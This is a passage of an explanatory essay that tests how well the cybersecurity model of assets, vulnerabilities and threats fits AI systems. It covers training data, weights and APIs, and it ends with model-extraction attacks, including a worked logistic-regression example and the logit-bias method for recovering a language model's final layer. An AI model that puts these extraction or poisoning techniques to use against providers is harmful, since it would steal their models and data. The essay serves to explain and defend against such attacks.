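# Assets, vulnerabilities and threats: how far a cybersecurity model fits AI systems

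## Assets, vulnerabilities and threats in ordinary cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the practice of protecting computer systems, and the information in them, from theft, damage and disruption. No organisation can protect everything equally well, so security staff usually begin by analysing risk. They identify what is worth protecting (assets), what flaws could expose it to harm (vulnerabilities), and who or what might cause that harm (threats). For example, valuable records are at risk when they are stored on a flawed server and someone wants to steal them, but the risk is much lower if either the flaw or the thief is absent.

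Standards bodies have documented this method several times. NIST, the US government's standards institute, sets it out for federal agencies in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which replaced the *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (2002). The international counterpart is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), known to practitioners as 27005. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), also known as RFC 4949, defines the terms internet engineers use and gives guidance on how to use them.

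Risk assessments can also be structured in other ways. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the 2022 international standard builds on an asset, threat and vulnerability method that was once part of a related standard, ISO/IEC 27001. The 2022 standard now includes an event-based approach as well as the asset-based one. NIST named threats, vulnerabilities, impact and likelihood as four elements of a classic risk assessment when it announced its 2012 guide. Assets are not listed separately, but impact implies them because harm has to be harm to something.

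### The terms, and where the standards differ

An asset is anything of value that an organisation wants to protect. Shirey limits the term to a system's resources: its data, services, processing power, bandwidth and equipment, and the buildings that house them. NIST includes anything the organisation values, such as its staff and reputation. If a hospital leaks patient files, the harmed asset under Shirey's definition is its data, while NIST's definition also covers the harm to its reputation.

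A vulnerability is a weakness in a particular system that a threat can exploit. All three documents use the word "weakness", but they differ on what else is required. For Shirey, someone must be able to exploit the flaw "to violate the system's security policy", so a system without a policy has, strictly speaking, no vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC requires only that exploitation could lead to an event with a negative consequence, and it counts weaknesses in protective measures as well as in assets. NIST requires a threat source that could exploit the weakness and no longer mentions policy. TaoSecurity's *Risk, Threat, and Vulnerability 101* (2005) quotes NIST's earlier definition, under which the flaw had to be able to cause "a security breach or a violation of the system's security policy". Whether the definition refers to policy matters much more for a system whose owners never managed to write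 down what it must not do than for a database.

Engineers also use "weakness" to mean a type of flaw that occurs in many systems. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of these types, such as failure to check the length of an input. The CVE catalogue, also public, records individual vulnerabilities in particular products and gives each a number.

A threat is a possible cause of harm to an asset, and it need not be deliberate. NIST gives the example of a server that goes offline. The cause could be a flood of hostile traffic, a malicious or careless administrator, a hardware fault or a power cut. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training text on AI and data protection, limits cybersecurity to deliberate interference by external actors, although the first attacker it mentions is a disgruntled employee. Shirey complains that people often say "threat" when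 they mean "vulnerability".

A threat actor is a person, group or system that could carry out an attack. The standards use broader terms. Shirey's "threat agent" and NIST's "threat source" can both be events that nobody caused, and ISO/IEC's "risk source" may be human, environmental or technical. An attack is a deliberate act that exploits a vulnerability, though Shirey also counts failed attempts. He distinguishes active attacks, which are meant to alter a system or affect how it runs, from passive ones, which are meant only to learn something from it.

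A control is a measure that lowers the chance of an attack or the harm it does. Passwords, encryption, backups and staff training are all controls. ISO/IEC notes that controls may not always have the effect people intend or assume.

The concept of risk connects assets, vulnerabilities and threats. NIST treats risk as a function of how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be. Shirey ties it to a particular threat, a particular vulnerability and a particular harmful result. ISO/IEC defines it more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad, but notes that information security is usually concerned with bad effects. In practice the three definitions are similar, because each requires a threat that can exploit a vulnerability. Shirey uses the term "dangling" for a threat with no vulnerability to exploit, or a vulnerability with no threat to exploit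 it, and neither implies any risk. NIST gives the example of SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in the text a user submits. It poses no risk to an organisation that has no database software.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security textbooks also teach the trio of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which is easy to confuse with assets, vulnerabilities and threats. Assets, vulnerabilities and threats are the parts of an analysis, while confidentiality, integrity and availability are properties that an asset has while it is secure. An attack does harm by removing at least one of these properties.

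Data is confidential if it reaches only people and programs authorised to receive it. It has integrity if nobody has changed, destroyed or lost it by accident or without permission. A system is available if authorised users can use it when they need it.

Integrity is the hardest of these to define. Shirey defines data integrity as the constancy of data values, regardless of whether the information is correct or its source is trustworthy. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* also requires information to stay reliable for its intended use. If a customer enters a false address and the database stores it unchanged, the record meets Shirey's definition but not the broader one. Which definition the builders use matters much more for a system that learns from text written by millions of strangers than for an address book.

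### A database server, from bug to patch

Suppose a chain of dental clinics keeps 200,000 patient records on a database server. The records are the asset. The server software does not check the length of one kind of incoming message, so an overlong message can overwrite memory beyond the space reserved for it. A sender who crafts such a message carefully can make the server run commands of the sender's choosing. Missing length checks are a weakness, a type of mistake programmers have made for decades, and the missing check in this version of this product is a vulnerability. The software's maker has found it, published a CVE entry and released a patch, which is a corrected version of the faulty code, but the clinics' administrator has not yet installed it.

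The threat actor is a criminal group that lives by extortion. Under NIST's approach, the clinics would judge such a group by its intent, capability and targeting. Its intent is to get money. Its capability includes attack code that somebody posted online soon after the patch came out. Its targeting consists of scanning the whole internet for unpatched servers, so it can find the clinics' server without ever having heard of the clinics. The group sends its message, takes over the server, copies the records and threatens to publish them. The clinics have lost confidentiality. They would also have lost availability if the group had scrambled the disk, and integrity if it had altered the allergies in the patients' files.

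The administrator then installs the patch, which removes the vulnerability by checking the length of each message and rejecting any that is too long. The administrator sends the attack message to a test copy of the server, and it has no effect.

Patching the vulnerability does not remove the threat. The group is still active, and it may wait, try another way in or move to an easier target, which NIST calls threat shifting. The patch does not bring back the stolen files either. Shirey lists four ways to deal with a risk. The clinics chose avoidance by removing the vulnerability, but they could instead have transferred the risk by buying insurance, limited it with controls that reduce the loss, or accepted it. Shirey points out that most systems have vulnerabilities, and that even one that is easy to exploit may be tolerable if an attacker has little to gain from it.

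In practice, an attack may exploit several vulnerabilities in a row, and the same vulnerability may be used in many attacks. NIST therefore warns against matching threats and vulnerabilities one to one, and recommends using scenarios that follow a chain of events from its source to the harm.

### What the example takes for granted

The database example fits the model neatly partly because a database is a convenient thing to protect. The example relies on five assumptions, which the standards mostly build into their definitions without justification.

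First, **assets can be listed and separated**. The clinics can list their records, server software, backups and administrator's password. Each item has a particular location, and the staff can lock up, copy or replace one without touching the rest. Shirey similarly describes a system component as a part with specified functions and interfaces that people treat as existing independently of the other parts. Published lists of AI assets are attempts to treat data and models the same way.

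**Access is either authorised or not.** Shirey's glossary defines an authorisation as an approval for someone or something to use a resource, perhaps only in a certain way, such as reading without writing. In the classic model, an abstract gatekeeper called the reference monitor checks every access. The definitions of confidentiality and availability both refer to authorised users. Inside attackers already complicate this distinction, because they have permission to use a resource but use it in a way that the person who gave the permission did not approve. For example, a receptionist at the clinics who looks up a neighbour's file has passed every access check. Still, the clinics can specify which files a receptionist may open and for what purpose, and with some effort they can make the software enforce some of these rules.

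**A vulnerability can be a deviation from a specification.** The server should run commands only for users who have logged in, but the bug lets a stranger run them. Nobody at the clinics or the software company would dispute that the server is not doing what it should. Shirey also allows for vulnerabilities in the design or specification itself, so software may follow both exactly and still be unsafe. Even then, the analyst has a security policy to compare the design with. The looser definitions from NIST and ISO/IEC mention no policy, and an analyst could apply either without one.

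Programmers can check a fix. The patch is a few lines long, so a competent programmer can read it and see that it blocks every overlong message, whatever the message contains. That is much stronger assurance than seeing one test attack fail. In the strictest computer security tradition, verification means comparing each level of description with the next: the security model with the specification, the specification with the source code, and the source code with the code that the machine runs. Shirey therefore wants a reference monitor to be small enough for people to analyse and test. Many real patches fall short of this standard, and some introduce new bugs, but in those cases there is a specific mistake to find.

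Finally, **the protected thing does not act by itself**. The clinics, for example, have no reason to ask whether the patient records might copy themselves to another machine. Shirey distinguishes system entities, which are active (people, organisations, automated processes), from system resources, such as data, services and equipment. The glossary's diagram of an attack has the attacker on one side, the resource with its vulnerability on the other, and the countermeasures in between. The Bell-LaPadula model, a mathematical model of confidentiality, made a similar division in 1973, comparing the clearance of a "subject" with the classification of an "object". Software can be an entity in this scheme, and a hijacked server may attack other servers, but it does so for whoever hijacked it.

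### How a learned system is made and used

Programmers wrote the database server as a series of instructions. To make a learned system, they write a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for adjusting them. Large language models have billions of parameters or more.

The procedure needs data, meaning examples of the task. For a spam filter these might be a million emails, each with a label that marks it as spam or not. It also needs a loss function, which turns the error on an example into a number. Write θ for all the parameters together, f_θ(x) for the system's output on input x, y for the right label and ℓ for the penalty. Training is then a search for values of θ that make the average penalty over the n examples small:

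L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The parameters usually start out random. The training program takes a batch of examples, works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) collects the slopes of the loss for each parameter and η sets the size of the step. After many such steps, each on another batch, the loss is low, and the developers test the result on examples they kept out of training.

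A language model learns in the same way from ordinary text. The input is a stretch of writing, and the label is the next token (a word or a piece of one). If the model gave that token probability p, the penalty is −ln p, which is about 0.69 when p is 1/2 and about 4.6 when p is 1/100. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on judgements about which of several answers is best.

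Nobody writes a rule such as "treat messages about lottery winnings as spam". If the finished filter follows such a rule, the rule is spread across the parameters, mixed with everything else the filter has learned. A developer who dislikes the rule has no line of code to delete and will usually train the model further, which changes many parameters at once.

After training, a model's parameters are stored in a file. A company that sells access to the model loads the file onto its servers and offers an API, an interface through which a person or program sends an input and receives an output. Each exchange is called a query. A query runs the model without changing its parameters. The output may be a label, a set of probabilities or a passage of text. Language models produce text one token at a time, usually with some randomness, so the same query can produce different answers. Customers never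 see the file unless the developer has published it, as developers of open-weight models do.

Most of these systems have no full specification of correct behaviour, because developers turn to learning mainly for tasks whose rule they cannot write down. Nobody can define a picture of a seven in terms of pixels. People can only give examples, which cover a tiny fraction of the possible images. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, each 28 pixels square with 256 shades of grey. The number of possible images of that size is 1,889 digits long. Countless functions agree on all 60,000 examples and so have the same training loss, but disagree on other images. Most possible images look like static and have no right answer to specify.

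The loss function does not fill the gap, because it measures how closely the model's outputs match the labels, including the wrong ones. When the task is to give a helpful answer to anything a stranger may ask, reasonable people also disagree about what the label should have been.

Some AI outputs can be checked against exact rules. A proof checker can settle whether a model's formal proof is valid, and the rules of chess settle whether its move is legal. Developers can also set partial requirements, such as that a model must never reveal another customer's data. For everything else, they settle for a test score. The developers of a spam filter that scores 99 per cent release it knowing that it will misfile about one message in a hundred. They don't want these errors, but the errors violate no specification, which is one reason people dispute whether such a flaw is a vulnerability.

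## What an AI system has to protect: data, parameters and interfaces

The dental clinics could list what they had to protect and name somebody responsible for each item. A company that trains a language model and sells access to it can start the same way. Besides laptops, payroll files and passwords, it has its training data, the parameters that training produced, and the API customers use to reach the model. The table assumes that the company took much of its data from the web, keeps its parameters secret and charges for queries.

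| | Training data | Parameters | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns or controls it | Many parties: authors, website owners, data vendors, the people described, and the developer for its own labels and selection | The developer, though anyone who obtains a copy controls that copy | The company that runs the service, often on a cloud provider's machines |
| What gives it value | Coverage and accuracy, and the cost of collecting, cleaning and labelling | They are the result of the whole training run, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model from them | Revenue, customers' reliance on the service, and the private text that passes through it |
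| Loss of confidentiality | A stranger reads private records or copies a costly dataset | A stranger copies the file and runs the model without the developer's oversight | A stranger reads customers' queries and answers, or steals their access keys |
| Loss of integrity | False, mislabelled or malicious examples get into the data | Somebody alters or swaps the parameters, and the model behaves differently | Somebody alters queries or answers on the way, or connects customers to the wrong model |
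| Loss of availability | The developer cannot retrain or investigate the model, but the finished model still works | Nobody can run the model until the developer restores a backup | Customers get late answers, no answers or a ruinous bill |

### Training data

The company controls part of its data much as the clinics control their records. It can license archives, write examples itself and pay people to label or rank answers. But most of the text behind a large language model comes from public web pages. Authors usually hold the copyright, website owners decide what the pages contain, and the people named on them may have privacy rights. *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, states that European data protection law requires security measures to protect people's free exercise of their rights as well as the information itself. The company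 can secure its own copy of the pages, but it can't control what other people publish before it collects the next one.

Public web pages used as training data are not secret, so a competitor who broke in would mainly want the work the company had added, such as its choice of pages, its methods for removing junk, and the labels it paid for. But if a hospital supplies patient files for a diagnostic model, a leak of those files does the same harm as a leak from the hospital's own server.

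Integrity is harder. Shirey's definition ignores whether data is correct, so if a company copies a million false statements from the web unchanged, their integrity is intact. Ordinary controls can secure integrity in this sense. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) point out that a training program typically needs only to read the dataset, so a developer can deny it write permission.

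A model learns from the content of its data, so somebody has to judge whether that data is reliable for its purpose. People cannot do this by reading it all. At 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, one person would take about 230,000 years to get through ten trillion words, the scale of a large modern training set. Developers therefore rely on automatic filters and spot checks, and attackers can try to slip poisoned pages past them.

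Availability also works differently for training data. The clinics' staff need patient files every day, whereas a trained model answers queries without its training set. A company that loses the data cannot retrain the model or find out why it learned something, but its customers notice no change. For the same reason, deleting a document from the dataset does not delete what the model has learned from it.

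### Parameters

In a 2024 report on protecting model weights, the American research institute RAND called them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work. Producing them takes large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and RAND warned that a thief could abuse them almost without restraint.

Parameters are also easy to carry. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Once somebody has copied the file, its owner cannot recall the copy. The clinics cannot recall their stolen records either, but the thief of a model gets a working system. Whoever runs an API can log queries, refuse some of them and close the accounts of customers who misuse the model, but none of these controls apply to a stolen copy. A thief can also train the model further, for example to stop it refusing dangerous requests.

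The owner may not know about the theft. SecurityWeek's coverage of the RAND report noted that skilled intruders can copy weights without altering the original. It gave the example of a model that detects financial fraud, whose stolen weights could help a criminal work out how to avoid detection.

The usual controls on secret files apply, including encryption, few copies and few people with access. The file's size also helps the defender. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the file to ten megabytes a second, stealing a two-terabyte file takes more than two days, which gives staff time to notice. But the company has to load the parameters onto many servers to sell access to the model, and each server is another place to steal them from.

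In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular summarises the RAND report that its chief executive co-wrote. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and recommends a preliminary set of protections for each. SL5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state institutions. A company has to plan years ahead to reach SL5, because it depends on how the company builds its data centres and buys its hardware.

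This scale fits the ordinary security model well because it does not depend on how the AI model behaves. It treats the parameters as a valuable file in a known place and rates the protections by how strong an attacker they could stop, as a bank might rate its vault.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) later extended the approach to an asset that fits it much less well, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. It lists 44 ways to attack these insights, in nine categories, and proposes five security levels as a way to describe protection, not as requirements. A company can keep its weights in one place, but know-how is spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's heads, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation or by leaving a screen in view. RAND concludes that insights are far harder to contain. The clinics'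 assumption that assets can be listed and separated therefore holds for the parameters but not for the knowledge that produced them.

To protect the integrity of the parameters, a developer can compute a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one parameter. The check is reliable and takes little computation. It also matters for open-weight models, because their developers have deliberately given up confidentiality but users still want to know that they have downloaded the genuine file. A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the developer released, so it can't show whether the model had already learned something harmful from poisoned data.

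### The API

An API earns its operator money, and customers build products on it and send it confidential contracts, medical questions and source code. The operator protects all this mostly as any online service would, by checking access keys, encrypting traffic and keeping customers' conversations separate.

Attackers can also use the API to reach the other two assets. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) defines a "black-box" attacker as someone who has a valid access key but no access to the model, its code or its data, and can only send queries and read the replies. This was the most common level of attacker knowledge in the paper's collection of attack scenarios, with 17 occurrences. Such an attacker passes every access check, but each reply reveals something about the parameters, and enough replies may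 let a customer copy the model's behaviour.

A developer can reduce the leak by returning less information, for instance a label without its probabilities, though any output reveals something. Many attacks require output details such as these probabilities, so Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues treat them as a separate asset.

Queries can also overload the API. In a conventional denial-of-service attack, the attacker floods a server with requests or sends one malformed request that crashes it. An attacker can overload a language model with less effort, because some valid queries require far more computation than others. Generating one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter the model uses, so an answer of T tokens from a model that uses N parameters takes about 2NT operations. By this estimate, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes fifty times as many operations as one of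 200. The true ratio is higher, because the model also compares each new token with the ones before it.

Suppose a service can generate 200,000 tokens a minute, enough to give 1,000 customers a short answer each. An attacker who sends 20 requests a minute and gets 10,000 tokens in reply to each uses all of that capacity. A limit on the number of requests would hardly affect an attacker who sends so few. The operator can limit tokens or cap the length of answers instead, but either measure also restricts honest customers who want long reports. Unlike the administrator of the clinics' server, who could patch the faulty length check, the operator has no faulty code to patch, because long answers are part of what the company sells.

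If the operator rents more machines whenever demand rises, the attack costs it money but the service stays up. The loss may also fall on one of the operator's customers, such as a shop that puts a rented model behind a public chat window and pays for every token that strangers make the model produce. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the American non-profit MITRE, lists this as "cost harvesting". Such an attack may cause financial loss without compromising confidentiality, integrity or availability.

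### How harm passes from one asset to another

The clinics could secure their backups separately from their server software. An AI system's training data, parameters and API are harder to secure separately, because developers use the data to produce the parameters, and customers see the parameters' effects in every answer the API returns.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues divide an AI system's assets into eight types: inputs, outputs, output details, datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters (the settings that developers choose for the model, its data and its training), the criteria for testing or monitoring the model, and the results of those tests. Test results are included because they show where a model fails, which helps anyone who wants to attack it.

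They also replace the yes-or-no question of whether an asset is confidential or intact with nine things an attacker may be able to do. Four refine confidentiality: inspecting all of an asset, inspecting part of it, inferring its properties indirectly, and merely monitoring when somebody uses it. Four more refine integrity: making arbitrary changes, making limited changes, influencing the asset through something else, and contributing to it without being able to read it. They leave availability undivided, and the ninth ability is to withhold the asset.

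Suppose a company trains a model on a dataset with two halves, one from a source an attacker controls and one from a trusted source. Inspectors check the attacker's half, so the attacker can make only changes small enough to escape notice. The attacker cannot see the trusted half. The attacker can still contribute to the dataset as a whole, and so can influence the model's parameters and, through them, the answers customers receive, without needing access to the parameter file or the servers.

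A customer can also inspect the parameters indirectly by sending chosen queries through the interface. Because models memorise some of their training examples, the same customer may learn things about the dataset, even though the company never put it on the servers that run the model. Encryption and access rules protect the stored dataset but not the examples the model has memorised.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say that an attacker's ability usually weakens as it passes from one asset to the next, but the harm does not necessarily shrink with it. They rank contributing among the weakest abilities, yet describe it as uniquely devastating for AI because it makes prompt injection and some poisoning possible.

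### The ordinary software around the model

Conventional security analysis transfers most easily to the machines and programs around the model. Foundjem and colleagues sort the assets of an AI system into five layers:

- data, including datasets, models and their parameters, source code, libraries, passwords and keys
- software, including APIs, applications and virtual machines
- storage, including databases and files
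- systems, meaning servers, clusters and data centres
- networks, including firewalls, routers and load balancers

Anyone who ran a data centre before machine learning became common would recognise almost all of these assets. The vulnerabilities listed for the lower layers are also familiar: misconfigured software, weak authentication in storage and unpatched firmware. The entries for the data layer are mostly attacks, such as poisoning, evasion and model stealing. The flaws that these attacks exploit are much harder to name than the attacks themselves.

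A second table in the paper sorts the assets by their role in building and running a model. Its five categories are data, model artefacts (such as saved weights), the "execution surface" (such as the API), the supply chain of outside libraries and packaged software, and engineers' records of experiments and monitoring. Parameters belong to the data layer in the first scheme and to model artefacts in the second, but the second puts adapters, small sets of extra parameters that customise a model, under data. If a company gives each category to a different team, nobody may end up protecting the adapters.

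Foundjem and colleagues then collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and 55 from research papers. AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o did much of the reading, working through 300 articles sampled from 4,820. The figure of 93 is best taken as a count of what these sources contained, because it mixes laboratory demonstrations with real events, some of which were not attacks on an AI system. For example, the 12 incidents include a fraud in which criminals used AI to clone a company director's voice. They also include the theft of $50 million from the DAO, a cryptocurrency fund, for which the researchers could not name any model.

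Their survey of code is more useful here. They searched GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, for popular machine learning projects and added a few from a database of Python vulnerabilities. The abstract gives the total as 854 repositories, but the detailed description of the method lists 834 from GitHub and 11 from the Python database, which makes 845. They then searched the projects' public bug reports for CVE numbers and found that 86 repositories had at least one. Three quarters of those 86 were libraries, frameworks and other tools for building AI systems, so a flaw in one can spread to many products.

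Most of the vulnerabilities found would be familiar to the clinics' administrator. Denial of service was the most common, with 951 occurrences. Improper input validation, meaning a failure to check what a user sends, came up regularly, as did heap-based buffer overflows, which are closely related to the missing length check in the clinics' server. TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, accounted for the most vulnerabilities of any component, with 184. The rest of the top ten included the Linux kernel, the text editor Vim, the encryption library OpenSSL and the image library Pillow, which affected 11 repositories, more than any other component in the top ten.

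These counts show which bugs people discuss, so they are a poor guide to which projects are dangerous. A project looks clean if its users never mention a CVE number, and the repository with the most vulnerabilities was a collection of Python tutorials. The paper is also careless in places. For example, it assigns CVE-2024-3099 both to a flaw in handling web requests and to a trick of swapping synonyms to get past a filter. Still, the main finding, that AI systems have the ordinary bugs of the software they are built from, is plausible and does not depend on exact totals.

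The old method works well for CVE-2025-32434, one of the bugs on their list. The bug is in software that loads saved weights, and it lets a malicious weights file run an attacker's commands on the computer that opens it. Although the file contains a model, the vulnerability has nothing to do with learning. Programmers can find and correct the faulty code, then publish a patch that protects users who install it from that attack, whatever the weights file contains. Confidentiality, integrity and availability mean the same for that computer as they did for the clinics' server.

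### Starting from assets or from attacks

An analyst can begin with a list of assets and ask what could happen to each, or begin with known attacks and ask which would work. ENISA's 2020 report, an early example of the asset-first approach for AI, sets out five steps: decide which security properties the system should have, map its parts, identify the assets, identify threats to them, and look for vulnerabilities. The report carries out the first four steps in general terms but defers most of the fifth, because vulnerabilities depend on the particular use.

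ENISA's asset list has six categories: data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts. It is broader than the lists from Intel or from Foundjem and colleagues because it includes people and procedures. ENISA also considers how a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability may harm ten other properties, including safety, robustness and explainability. Safety, for instance, may suffer from a loss of integrity or availability. This is true but incomplete, because a model can give dangerous advice even when nobody has tampered with it and its server never fails.

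The newest international standard, ISO/IEC 27090 on security threats to AI systems, begins with attacks. ISO/IEC (2026) published it on 14 October 2026. According to IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a consultancy's guide to the standard, it covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including poisoning, evasion, model stealing and prompt injection, with about a page on each describing the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and limit it. An annex maps the attacks to assets and to stages in a system's life, so someone responsible for the training data, for example, can look up what threatens it.

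This order has a drawback. IsecT complains that the standard largely disregards accidents, design flaws and insiders. ENISA had explicitly included the employee who corrupts a dataset by mistake. Such a mistake doesn't fit naturally in a list of attacks, although it may do the same damage to the dataset as an attack.

NIST starts instead from the results an organisation wants. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers three areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to these areas, as earlier profiles did for manufacturing and finance. NIST released the Profile as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026, and planned to follow it with an initial public draft during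 2026. In its report on a January 2026 workshop, NIST describes the discussion as input for the next draft and lists the need for a consistent AI taxonomy among the themes. That request is reasonable, because the published lists differ widely in how they classify something as basic as parameters.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues make the fullest argument for starting from assets. They object that an analyst who starts from attacks, as ATLAS encourages, has to trace every step of every attack through the whole product, then repeat most of that work when a new attack appears. They want the analyst to go through the product's vulnerabilities once instead and record what each one lets an attacker do to each asset. Suppose a flaw in an upload form lets outsiders contribute to the training data. When researchers publish a new poisoning attack that needs only this ability, the analyst can see from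 the record that it applies.

Working asset by asset can also expose gaps that a general list of attacks would hide. ENISA mentions STRIDE as one of the most prominent methods of identifying threats. Its checklist covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For example, a developer might train a model on photographs of road signs taken by cameras that sign each picture cryptographically. Nobody can fake a picture's source or alter it without detection, so the pictures pass the checks for spoofing and tampering. The labels do not pass, because staff add them later and someone could relabel a stop sign as a speed limit without invalidating any signature.

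The asset-first method still depends on knowledge of attacks. An analyst who has recorded that outsiders can contribute to a dataset needs research on poisoning to know how much that matters, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues accept that catalogues such as ATLAS complement their approach. The method is most helpful with parts a company gets from others. Few companies train a model from scratch, and those that buy one can rarely see how the seller made it. With this method, the buyer writes down and justifies its assumptions, for example that nobody outside the seller's firm could contribute to the training data. Others can then challenge those assumptions, though the buyer usually cannot check whether they are true.

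## Copying models and training data through permitted queries

A customer with a valid account can copy an AI model, or recover some of its training data, by sending queries and studying the answers. AI developers therefore can't safely assume, as the dental clinics could with their records, software and passwords, that their assets are separate or that an outsider must get past an access check to steal them.

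In its AI Exchange, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, lists three routes to model theft. A thief can break into a live system and read the model's parameters from a file, steal them from the environment where engineers build the model, or reconstruct the model by using it. The routes have similar effects, but OWASP separates them because they require different controls. Break-ins are ordinary file theft, and the usual protections for secret files apply. Reconstruction through use, which researchers call model extraction, needs no break-in.

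### Solving for the parameters

The easiest model to extract is logistic regression, a common formula for yes-or-no predictions such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and turns the total into a probability. With two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Anyone can reverse the last step. If the model returns the probability p, the total was ln(p/(1 − p)), called the log-odds. Each answer therefore gives the attacker an equation whose only unknowns are the weights and the bias.

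Suppose an API returns 0.269 for the input (0, 0), 0.5 for (1, 0) and 0.731 for (0, 1). The log-odds are −1, 0 and 1.

- At (0, 0) both weights drop out, so b = −1.
- At (1, 0) the total is w₁ + b = 0, so w₁ = 1.
- At (0, 1) the total is w₂ + b = 1, so w₂ = 2.

The attacker now has the whole model and never needs to pay for a fourth query.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that a logistic model with d inputs can be copied with d + 1 queries, as long as no query is a combination of the others. They trained such models on several datasets and copied each one, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested. At the prices Google then planned to charge, copying a model would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries does not depend on how much training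 data the owner used, so spending more on data does not make the model more expensive to copy.

The researchers also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts at two commercial services. Copying a model on Amazon's service that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds. BigML offered decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of questions and have no smooth formula to invert. The researchers instead used the confidence value in each answer to identify the path an input had taken through the tree. They recovered one tree with 1,150 queries and another with 4,013.

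Neural networks are harder to copy because their equations are not linear, so an attacker has to search for a solution by gradient descent, much as a developer does when training a model. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, Tramèr and colleagues needed 11,125 queries, or five per parameter, to make a copy that matched the original on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters would take five trillion queries, and nobody has shown that the search would succeed at that size.

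### The final layer of a commercial language model

An attacker can still recover part of a large model exactly. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this for the last layer of models that OpenAI sold through its API (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

To produce the next token, a language model passes the text so far through a series of layers, which condense it into a list of h numbers called the hidden state. The final layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. Meta's early LLaMA models, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers.

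Because so few numbers determine so many scores, the scores cannot all vary independently. For example, a toy model might have three tokens, a hidden state of one number, and W = (1, 2, 3). If the hidden state is 2, the scores are (2, 4, 6), and if it is −1, they are (−1, −2, −3). Someone who sees only the scores will notice that they always lie on one line, and can infer from this that the hidden state has one number. They can also work out W except for its scale, since W = (2, 4, 6) with hidden states half as large would give the same scores.

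The real attack works the same way. The attacker sends more than h random prompts, collects the full list of scores for each, and counts how many independent directions the lists span, which gives h. The same calculation yields the matrix W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix. This unknown matrix corresponds to the unknown scale in the toy model.

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token, and measured their scores relative to it. They rebuilt the full list of scores by repeating this across the vocabulary, which takes about 25,000 queries per prompt for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

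"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (Carlini et al., 2024) describes how researchers, with OpenAI's permission, recovered the final layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. The models' hidden sizes, meaning how many numbers are in each hidden state, were 1,024 and 2,048. The researchers also found the hidden sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the sizes and asked them not to publish the GPT-3.5 figures. They did not extract the final layers of the GPT-3.5 models, but estimated that doing so would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other.

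Carlini and colleagues did not obtain the rest of any model. This algebra does not work on the earlier layers because they contain non-linear steps, and the researchers saw no obvious way around that. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the final layer, although the hidden size gives some indication of a model's total size, which OpenAI had kept secret.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. A provider can remove the bias feature, replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refuse to combine it with log-probabilities. The last option makes the attack about ten times as expensive but does not prevent it, because the researchers could also rebuild the scores from the bias alone. As with the patch on the clinics' server, engineers found the feature that leaked and restricted it. But this feature was working as designed, and honest customers lost something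 they had used.

### Copying behaviour by distillation

A competitor who wants a good model does not need the original's parameters. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The training procedure is the usual one, except that the teacher's answer T(x) takes the place of the correct label:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), T(xᵢ))

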